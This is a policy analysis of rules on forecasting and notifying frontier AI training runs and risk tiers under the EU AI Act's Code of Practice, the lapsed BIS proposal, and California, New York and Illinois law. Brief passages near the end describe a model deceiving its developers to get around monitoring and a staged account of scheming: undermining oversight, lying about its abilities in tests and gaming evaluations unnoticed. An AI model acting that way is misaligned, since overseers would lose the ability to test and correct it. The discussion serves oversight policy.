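The wording also covers models that a company never sells, because a signatory forecasts when it will "have" a more capable model. The duty in Article 52, by contrast, is best read as limited to models meant for the EU market.

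Since companies write their own tiers, they also decide how much warning a forecast gives. Suppose two companies measure cyber ability by how long a hacking task takes a human expert, and each has a model that can handle ten-hour tasks. One sets its next tier at 40 hours and the other at 400. If the length of task their models can handle doubles every five months, the first company will reach its next tier in ten months and the second in about 27.

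### Who receives it, and when

Signatories send the forecast to the AI Office as part of their framework. They must confirm the framework, meaning settle its final text, within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) and at least two weeks before they release the model. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The company in the earlier worked example, which trains for 55 days and files its notice on day 14, would therefore have to confirm its first framework by day 42. The AI Office would receive it by about day 49, the day the model passes 10^25 FLOP. A company that filed its notice late would probably deliver its first forecast late too.

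After that, signatories must keep the information current. They must reassess the framework every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate, for example because a model is likely to gain materially different capabilities. The assessment covers the next 12 months. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and signatories must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

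Yearly updates would be slow for forecasting, because the length of task a model can handle grows more than fivefold in a year if it doubles every five months. The general duty to keep the framework current therefore matters more than the annual assessment, but signatories have some discretion over when a forecast is outdated.

### If the forecast is wrong

Measure 1.1 sets no penalty for a wrong forecast. Under the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. A company whose model reaches the next tier a year earlier than forecast has not broken the Code for that reason alone. But a company that knowingly leaves a wrong estimate in its framework breaches the duty to keep it current.

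The Code is voluntary, but signing it has legal effects. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it can take their commitments under the Code into account when setting fines. A provider that hasn't signed doesn't have to forecast when it will reach the next risk tier, but it must still comply with Article 55 in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without explaining what that means in practice.

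A wrong forecast mainly disrupts the company's own plans. Its framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and under Measure 4.2 it may not develop, release or use a model whose risks it has not found acceptable. A company that expected to reach a tier in 2029 but reaches it in 2027 may have to hold the model back while it builds the safeguards.

Measure 4.2 also requires a signatory to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. A company that forecasts that its model will reach the next tier in three months would find it hard to justify doing nothing. This is good for safety, but it gives companies a reason to prefer later forecast dates.

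### How this differs from Article 52

| | Article 52 notice | Tier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, binding on all providers | Voluntary code, for signatories |
| Subject | One model's training compute, in most cases | The company's future capability, risk by risk |
| Content | A compute figure and how the provider estimated it | A date range or probabilities, with reasons |
| When due | Within two weeks of the provider knowing | With the framework, then with each update |
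| If it never arrives | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Evidence that the signatory is not adhering to the Code |

A compute forecast is easier to make and to check than a forecast of when a model will reach a risk tier. To forecast a tier, a company has to predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model and how well that model will do on tests that may not exist yet.

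One advantage of the tier forecast is that a company can make it years ahead, before choosing the model that will reach the tier. An Article 52 notice concerns a model that the company is already planning or training, so it may arrive only months before release. Together, the forecast and the notice would give officials a rough date for a dangerous capability and later a firm warning about a particular large model.

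### The Taskforce and aggregate forecasts

Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice discuss how to apply it in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Taskforce's purpose as coherent application of the Code and links to its rules of procedure and list of members.

The Taskforce discussed tier forecasts at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants considered ways to estimate when models might reach higher levels of capability, including combining different companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry. Measure 1.1 already allows signatories to take into account aggregate forecasts and other estimates that they produce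 with other providers.

The method used to combine forecasts would matter a great deal. Suppose three companies put their chances of reaching a certain cyber tier within a year at 60%, 30% and 15%. The average is 35% and the median is 30%. Either figure describes a typical company, but the AI Office may care more about when the first model reaches the tier. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one company reaches the tier would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85), or about 76%. The outcomes are linked, because the companies use similar methods and chips, so the true figure would probably lie between 60% and 76%, well above the 35% average.

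The companies would also have to forecast when they will reach a shared reference level, such as a given score on a given set of tests, because one company's next tier may be another's current one. They would make this forecast alongside those for their own tiers.

A pooled forecast can be shared more widely than any one company's plans. But competitors that exchange confidential product plans risk breaching competition law, so an independent body would probably have to collect the estimates and release only the combined figure. The group must also be large enough to hide individual estimates, because if only two companies contribute to an average, each can work out the other's figure exactly.

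The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered other subjects, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office explained how companies can learn about risk by analysing how people use a released model. This is somewhat relevant to the forecasts, because the Code asks signatories to use their best efforts to inform their forecasts with monitoring after release. Participants also discussed clauses that might let a company proceed because a competitor has deployed something unsafe. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Such a clause would weaken the link between a tier forecast and the safeguards planned for that tier.

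The Taskforce does not appear to have published an aggregate forecast by early December 2026.

### Writing a forecast with METR's template

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template that companies can copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It includes a section on estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. For each risk, a company states the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a given number of months, and gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate of when this will happen. A 10th percentile of six months means the company estimates a 10% chance of exceeding that tier within six months. The company also gives its justification, assumptions and uncertainties.

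METR's example tier for cyber offence is reached when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a company's best model can already solve ten-hour challenges at that rate, so the company sets its next tier at 40 hours. Getting from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings. In the company's own tests, the length of challenge its models can solve has doubled about every five months, though anything from 3.5 to 8 months would fit the data. Two doublings would therefore take about ten months, with a range of seven to 16.

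However, models come out in steps, and the company expects to finish its next three in 6, 12 and 18 months. On the central trend, the six-month model would manage 23-hour challenges and the 12-month model 53-hour ones, so the 12-month model would be the first to reach the tier. On the slow trend, the 18-month model would be the first. Even on the fast trend, the six-month model would manage only 33-hour challenges, short of the tier. But if today's model can handle 13-hour challenges, more than the tests showed, the fast trend would take the six-month model to about 43 hours, just past the tier.

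A framework dated 1 January 2027 might therefore include this entry.

| Part of the template | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline estimate | 70% probability of exceeding the current cyber tier within 12 months |
| 10th percentile | 1 July 2027 |
| 50th percentile | 1 January 2028 |
| 90th percentile | 1 July 2028 |
| Justification | Trend in the company's own tests, applied to its planned models |
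| Underlying assumptions | No change in training schedule; doubling time between 3.5 and 8 months |
| Uncertainty factors | Tests may underestimate the current model; a new training method could speed up progress |

The spread of forecast dates is more useful than the middle one. In METR's example, a company must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing a model at this tier before it develops one. If that upgrade takes nine months and the company plans by its 50th percentile, it would start in April 2027 and finish as the 12-month model arrived. In the one-in-ten case where the July 2027 model passes the tier, the company would have a dangerous model without adequate security for six months. It should start the upgrade immediately and be ready to delay the July model if early tests show that the model is performing better than expected.

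The template makes vague answers easy to spot. A company that leaves the 10th percentile blank or gives no assumptions has plainly left out information it could have supplied. METR does not claim that its tiers or safeguards are sufficient, and the Code does not prescribe them.

### What companies have published

Only some signatories of the Code must forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, because the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. The Commission's page on the Code lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

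Some published company frameworks are older than the final Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions that were current in November 2025.

| Company | Framework | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
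| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

Only drafts of Measure 1.1 were available when OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these versions. Companies have since had time to catch up. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the Code.

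There seems to be no public collection of signatories' forecasts. Signatories must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, but they can leave a forecast out of the published version because it reveals product plans. A published framework without dates therefore does not show that a company ignored Measure 1.1, since the company may have made a forecast and kept it confidential.

Public warnings about particular models are not a substitute for forecasts. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's highest cyber tier, the model already existed, so the statement was closer to a test result than to a forecast.

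### How well such forecasts have done

Experts outside the companies have often expected capabilities to arrive later than they did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave an AI system about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave it about 9%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

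A survey of biology and biosecurity experts, which the institute published the same month, covered a capability closer to a risk tier. Most of the experts thought that no AI model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so on the test used.

These forecasters did not have the companies' internal results. Those results should help, but company insiders get dates wrong too. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was too early for the industry as a whole. He was speaking in public, where an early date attracts attention. A company notifying a regulator in confidence has different incentives and may predict too late a date.

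These cases are too few to give an error margin for tier forecasts, and none is a tier forecast that a company filed. They suggest that errors of several years are possible even when the event is easy to define, and tiers are harder to define. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), finds that new capabilities are often difficult to predict, "even for developers", and that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. So a company could forecast its test score correctly and still be wrong about when its model becomes dangerous.

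Forecasts of the harm itself vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Decades may pass before anyone can tell which was closer. A tier forecast is much easier to judge, because within a year or two it will be clear whether the company has a model at that tier.

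### Vague or late forecasts

Companies may comply by giving a range too wide to be useful, such as one to eight years, or a date that is conveniently far away. An early date may oblige a company to start work on expensive safeguards and prompt questions from officials, while a late one has little effect on it until the tier is reached.

Pooling forecasts helps with part of this. If eight companies expect a shared reference level to be reached in about a year and one expects it in four, the AI Office knows which forecast to question. Pooling also cancels out some errors. If nine companies' forecasts are each typically off by ten months and their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by about 3.3 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between any two companies, the average will typically be off by about 7.5 months, and adding more companies barely improves it. The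 formula is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ is the typical error of one forecast, ρ the correlation and n the number of companies.

Shared errors are the more likely problem, because the companies watch the same trends and have the same reason to prefer late dates. If all nine forecast too late a date, averaging their forecasts will not correct the error.

Repeated updates deal with this better because they show a pattern. For example, a company might forecast in January 2027 that it will reach the next tier in mid-2029, change the date to mid-2030 in January 2028, and then announce in January 2029 that it reached the tier in autumn 2028. The changelog has to explain each revision, so officials can see whether the company had new evidence or was just postponing the date.

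The AI Office could also compare forecasts with outcomes across companies. Ten signatories with four risks each would file 40 forecasts. If the forecasts were well calibrated, companies would reach about four of the 40 tiers before the 10th-percentile date. If they reached 15 that early, officials would have good reason to treat the dates in the next round of forecasts as too late, although a single breakthrough that affected every company could produce the same result once. This comparison requires percentiles, but the Code allows plain date ranges, so the AI Office would have to persuade signatories to use something like METR's template.

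Scoring forecasts takes staff who follow the technology, and the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough of them. In a statement published with the Code, they wrote that nobody at the office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a technical foresight unit. The office now does some of this work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the office presented a review of technological developments, including capabilities and the automation of AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum. With its own view of where the frontier is heading, the office can challenge a forecast when it arrives instead of waiting years to see whether it was right.

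## American rules triggered by planned or started training

The European duties depend on what a company knows or can foresee about a model, whereas the United States government tried to base its rules on what the company planned to do. Between October 2023 and January 2025, it was building a system in which developers would have listed their large training runs before starting them. States that have since passed laws on frontier models kept some of the federal wording, but they use it mainly to decide whom the laws cover.

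### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. As in the EU, safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

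The order called for developers to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, began with a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. By September the department had initial responses from major developers and cloud providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. American officials have therefore legally compelled companies to provide information about AI training plans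 at least once. The answers are confidential, and outsiders cannot tell how accurate the plans were or what officials did with them.

### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS wanted to replace the one-off survey with a standing duty. Its proposal, in the Federal Register (2024) of 11 September, applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. They would have had to notify the bureau if they were engaged in either of two activities, or planned to be within six months:

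- conducting an AI training run that uses more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second.

At the 16-bit speed used in the earlier examples, a cluster of that size has about 101,000 H100 chips. It could reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. Companies would often have reported the cluster before the training, because they need the machines first. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold.

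The trigger for training was simpler than the definition of a dual-use foundation model. It covered any AI training run above the threshold, so even a very large weather model would have required a first notice, whereas the EU does not require notices about narrow models. BIS counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, but was less clear about what counts as one run. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26, but neither stage would alone. The proposal's definition of a training run included both kinds of training but did not require companies to add them together.

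Under the proposal, companies would email notices to BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each identifying the activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions covering at least the four subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. It would have seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for longer. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

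A company that had reported something and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. This would have been the main burden of reporting a run that never took place. For example, a developer that reported a planned run in April 2025 and cancelled it in May would have sent short emails until January 2027.

### How much warning the rule would have given

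A hypothetical company's board approves a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 11 January 2027. Training starts on 1 March and lasts 90 days at a steady rate, so the run passes 10^26 FLOP on 31 March. If the rule had taken effect, the company would have had to report the run in the notice due on 15 January, more than six weeks before training starts. If BIS had sent its questions on 29 January, the answers would have been due on 28 February, the day before training starts.

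If the board had met on 18 January instead, the run would first have appeared in the notice of 15 April. By then the company would have been halfway through training, and the model would have passed the threshold two weeks earlier. A quarterly schedule guarantees advance notice only of runs that a company plans at least three months ahead.

Under the EU rule, as the Commission reads it, the two weeks run from the approval. In the first case the EU notice would be due in late January, about ten days after the American one. In the second it would be due at the start of February, more than ten weeks before the American one. The EU notice also comes sooner for plans made far in advance. If the board approves in January a run that will start in December, the EU notice is due within weeks, while under the American proposal the company would first have reported the run in July. Under the quarterly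 schedule, the company and the agency would both have known the deadline for certain. An official checking a notice would only have had to establish whether the plan existed on 15 January, which is easier than finding the day on which a company knew something.

A company could still have argued about what counts as a plan, because the proposal doesn't define the word. It defines "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations, but the reporting provisions never use that term. In those regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A similar definition in the AI Act would have settled much of the dispute about Article 52, since a company could not have put off its deadline by declining to estimate.

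### Why BIS wanted the reports, and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Its reasons therefore concern defence, and only some are about safety. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS argued that the government had to know how many companies were developing advanced models, or planned to, before it could decide whether to stimulate development. BIS wanted test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security details because attackers could disable or manipulate a model. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models, for example to develop weapons. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting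 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), also presents the rule as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. The proposal would not have let BIS stop or delay a training run.

The reporting burden looked small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that few if any models then in use exceeded the model threshold. It put the work at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The bureau expected more companies to reach the thresholds as the technology advanced, but it planned to update the thresholds, which might limit the increase.

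BIS particularly invited comments on the three parts of the design it was least sure of: whether quarterly notices were the right frequency, how to collect and store the information, and where to set the thresholds. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", but its draft had companies announce their plans by email. On thresholds, Executive Order 14110 had counted only clusters in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits a second. BIS raised the speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the single-site requirement, which would have excluded some slower clusters and included fast ones spread over several buildings.

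The more serious objections were to the order itself. Critics, many of them Republicans, argued that Biden was using a law about military supply to regulate software, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. The legal argument had some force. The Act gives the government broad power to obtain information, which fits a survey of an industry well. A permanent duty on companies that sell mostly to consumers and businesses is a less natural use of that power, and a court might have asked how long an industry assessment can last. The innovation argument seems weaker against the reporting rule than against the order as a whole, because the rule called for a few hundred hours of paperwork from very large companies and put no conditions on training.

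### After the revocation

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The comment period had closed three months earlier, but BIS had not issued a final rule, and no company ever filed a quarterly notice. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

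The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the power to collect them came from the Defense Production Act. BIS held that power under an older order that delegates the President's authority. A later president could probably order a new survey without Congress, as long as that part of the Act remains in force. But reporting requirements based on an executive order can end as quickly as these did, so companies have less reason to build a compliance system around them than around a statute.

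### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to write and implement safety and security protocols before they began training a frontier model, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. Because both conditions must be met, a company that has only approved a run is not yet a frontier developer, however firm its plans. Under Executive Order 14110, an intention could have been enough. In the example, the company comes under SB 53 on 1 March, when training starts.

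The words about intention are necessary because California defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and no model fits that description at the start of a run. Without them, the company would become a frontier developer only on 31 March, when the total passed the threshold. California also adds up the operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which closes the gap that BIS left between stages.

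New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this version brought key definitions closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier developer differently, as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using that much computing power. An earlier amendment to the bill had included "intends to use", which the enacted text omits. A company could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover it until its run passes 10^26. But the law probably applies from the start of training, because nobody initiates a run after passing the threshold, and the words about initiating training would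 otherwise have no effect. In the example, the dispute concerns the 30 days between 1 and 31 March.

None of these definitions requires anyone to report that training has begun. They determine who is bound by the other duties, most of which concern a developer's frontier models, and a new developer may not have a frontier model until its model passes the threshold. Suppose a model being trained with 3 × 10^26 operations has used 6 × 10^25 of them when it deceives its developers to get around their monitoring. Such deception is a reportable incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company is a frontier developer, but it could argue that the model isn't a frontier model yet. That seems a poor reading, since the definition of a developer already treats a model in training as a frontier model, but a clearer text would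 have ruled it out.

Most of the heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but has almost no revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and have only the basic duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing a short report at release. The BIS proposal had no revenue test and would have covered such a start-up.

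### Registration in New York and Illinois

Registration is the closest that state law comes to early notice. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of administrative costs. Illinois has almost the same rule, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Because the rule covers development, a large company that trains its first frontier model in New York has to file before it starts.

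The statement has to describe the company but not any model. It gives the developer's names, addresses and main owners, and three people officials can contact. New York requires a new one every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the ownership of the model or any other reported information changes. A developer that registers in December 2026 can start five training runs in 2027 without filing anything more. Each state will publish a list of registered companies, whereas the EU has not yet published its list of models.

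New York opened its portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Companies have until 1 January to register. The statements go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois they go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

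Failing to register carries a penalty of $1,000 a day in both states, in addition to any other penalty under the same law. That comes to $90,000 over the 90-day run in the example, a tiny fraction of the run's cost. Both laws also apply this penalty to anyone who develops "a large frontier model", a term that neither defines. The larger threat is the civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, if the courts accept that it covers disclosure statements. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York could also take enforcement action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson would not explain how. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the New York Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

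Officials could turn registration into early notice without a new statute. Both laws let the agency decide what else the statement must contain, and both require a new statement when the reported information changes materially. If the New York form asked for training runs planned in the next six months, developers would have to report each newly approved run as a material change. The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. A company might object that the legislature listed only facts about ownership and contacts and never meant the form to cover training plans. When the state set out the registration requirements in September, Hochul said she would look for ways to build on the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

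### What the states learn before a release

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to submit, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it, so these summaries will give state officials some information about unreleased models. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to a different schedule. The states keep the summaries confidential.

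These reports may be more useful to a safety official than a training notice because they concern what the model might do, but they arrive later. A company can assess a model's internal use only once the model is usable, and by then its training has usually passed 10^26 operations. The laws also don't specify what a summary must include about the model, its size or its planned release.

Incident reports are due after something has happened. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief test, and reports there also go to the Attorney General. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the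 police, within 24 hours. In New York this does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae. Unlike Article 52, the "reasonable belief" test specifies what state of mind starts the clock.

The table applies the rules to the example, assuming that the company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026, has never trained a model of this size, operates only in California and will release the model in the EU and the United States on 1 September 2027.

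| Date in 2027 | What happens | First filing or publication it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The board approves the run | EU notice, due within two weeks |
| 1 March | Training starts | Safety framework on the company's website, under California's law |
| 31 March | The model passes 10^26 operations | None |
| June to August | Staff use the finished model | Summary of risks from internal use, to California |
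| 1 September | Release | Public transparency report; registration in New York and Illinois by this date |

California therefore gets no notice of the run itself. An official who saw a company publish its first safety framework might infer that a large run had begun. But most companies able to train at this scale already have frameworks, so officials would rarely have this clue.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how far a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply, with the aim of allowing earlier determinations. It must also prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. These criteria are meant to help developers plan, but they would also make it easier to add a notice duty later, since a company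 that knows before training that it is covered can also tell the regulator.

### Federal orders and bills of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's revoked order. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes one of the order's two main parts as a system for the voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" before public release. The order does not require licensing or advance clearance.

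An earlier version of the order would have asked developers to share covered models up to 90 days before release, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump withdrew the earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The signed order kept a classified government review of the models. In the example, officials would receive the model in early August at the earliest, about two months after training ended. They would have the model itself, whereas an EU notice gives officials little more than a number. For finding out what a model can do, 30 days with the model is probably more useful than six months with a compute estimate, but a company can decline to take part without breaking the law.

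The September accord between Trump and the AI companies is also voluntary, so it created no duty to notify anyone. Among the bills, the FRONTIER Act most closely resembles the state laws, because it would cover a developer when training starts but require information about the model only at deployment. One added sentence requiring the developer to tell the Commerce Department when a run begins would create a duty to notify. Representative Trahan's revised text may or may not include such a requirement.

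As of early December 2026, none of these measures appears to require a developer to notify an agency before training or before a model reaches a capability level. The Sanders and Casar bill, the AI Kill Switch Act and Amodei's outline do not appear to either.

The state rules may not last. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that seeks to counter state regulation of AI, and WilmerHale notes that in March 2026 his administration recommended that Congress adopt a single federal approach. If Congress overrode the state laws, the registers and quarterly summaries would end too, unless the federal law included its own. Even if Congress leaves the state laws in place, agencies in California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, but only for incident reports.

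### The rules side by side

| Rule | What starts the duty | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52(1) | The model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Without delay, within two weeks | European Commission (AI Office) | In force |
| BIS proposal under Executive Order 14110 | A run or cluster exists, or the company plans one within six months | More than 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 a second | 15 January, April, July and October | BIS | Never final; order revoked in January 2025 |
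| California, SB 53 | Training has begun, with the intention to pass the threshold (scope only) | More than 10^26 operations, cumulative | No notice of training; risk summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Registration beforehand, then every two years | DIGIT | In force from 1 January 2027 |
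| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, in Illinois | The same | Registration beforehand, then every year | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Registration required from 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A planned public release | "Covered frontier models" | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | In force, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Training has begun (scope only) | 10^26 operations | Publication at deployment | The public | Bill under revision |

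## Proposals to report capability findings below the danger level

A compute notice gives officials a model's size but little information about its abilities. Suppose a company notifies the Commission in January of a planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In April its testers find that a half-trained version can turn published software flaws into working attacks, which none of the company's earlier models could do. On the Commission's reading of Article 52, the company has already met its duty to notify, so it doesn't have to report the April result unless the Commission has excused the model from the stricter class.

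The American system had the same gap. Executive Order 14110 required developers to share the results of their red-team tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it did not require them to run specific evaluations or report when particular capabilities emerged.

Several researchers have proposed a warning trigger based on test results. Their proposals differ on what counts as a warning and who should receive it.

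### Precursory capabilities in zones

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argue that developers can break a dangerous capability into simpler skills and look for those first. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They count a skill as precursory if the dangerous action would be impossible without it. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, precision, hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

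The paper arranges the skills in zones by how close they are to the final act. Hand-eye coordination belongs in an early zone because people need it for countless harmless tasks, while lock-picking belongs in a much later one. The paper's example for AI is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In an early zone, the model can reason that other people can affect it. Later it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight, and later still it can lie about its abilities in tests. In the last zone, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

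Under one proposal, developers would report a precursory capability when they first identify it, before they deploy the model. The report would go to a national AI safety institute, a government body whose technical staff test advanced models. The closer the capability is to the danger level, the more strictly the institute would protect the report, up to classifying it as a state secret. The institute would also warn institutes in other countries that could keep the information equally safe.

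Pistillo and Stix present their proposal as a way to make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 more specific. In those commitments, companies promised to share more detailed information with "trusted actors" but did not say what they would share or when.

The burglar example doesn't meet the strict definition of a precursory capability, because a thief with explosives, or with a friend on the bank's staff, doesn't need to pick locks. A model might likewise reach a dangerous result by a route that nobody had listed, and its developer could truthfully report no precursory capabilities until then. In the scheming example, a model in the last zones can also defeat the tests that are supposed to trigger the reports. Officials would therefore depend on reports from the early zones, where the skills are common and are the weakest evidence of danger.

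### A clearinghouse for reports

Pistillo and Stix agree with O'Brien and colleagues that someone in government should act as an information clearinghouse. In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues described how this might work, adapting a cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

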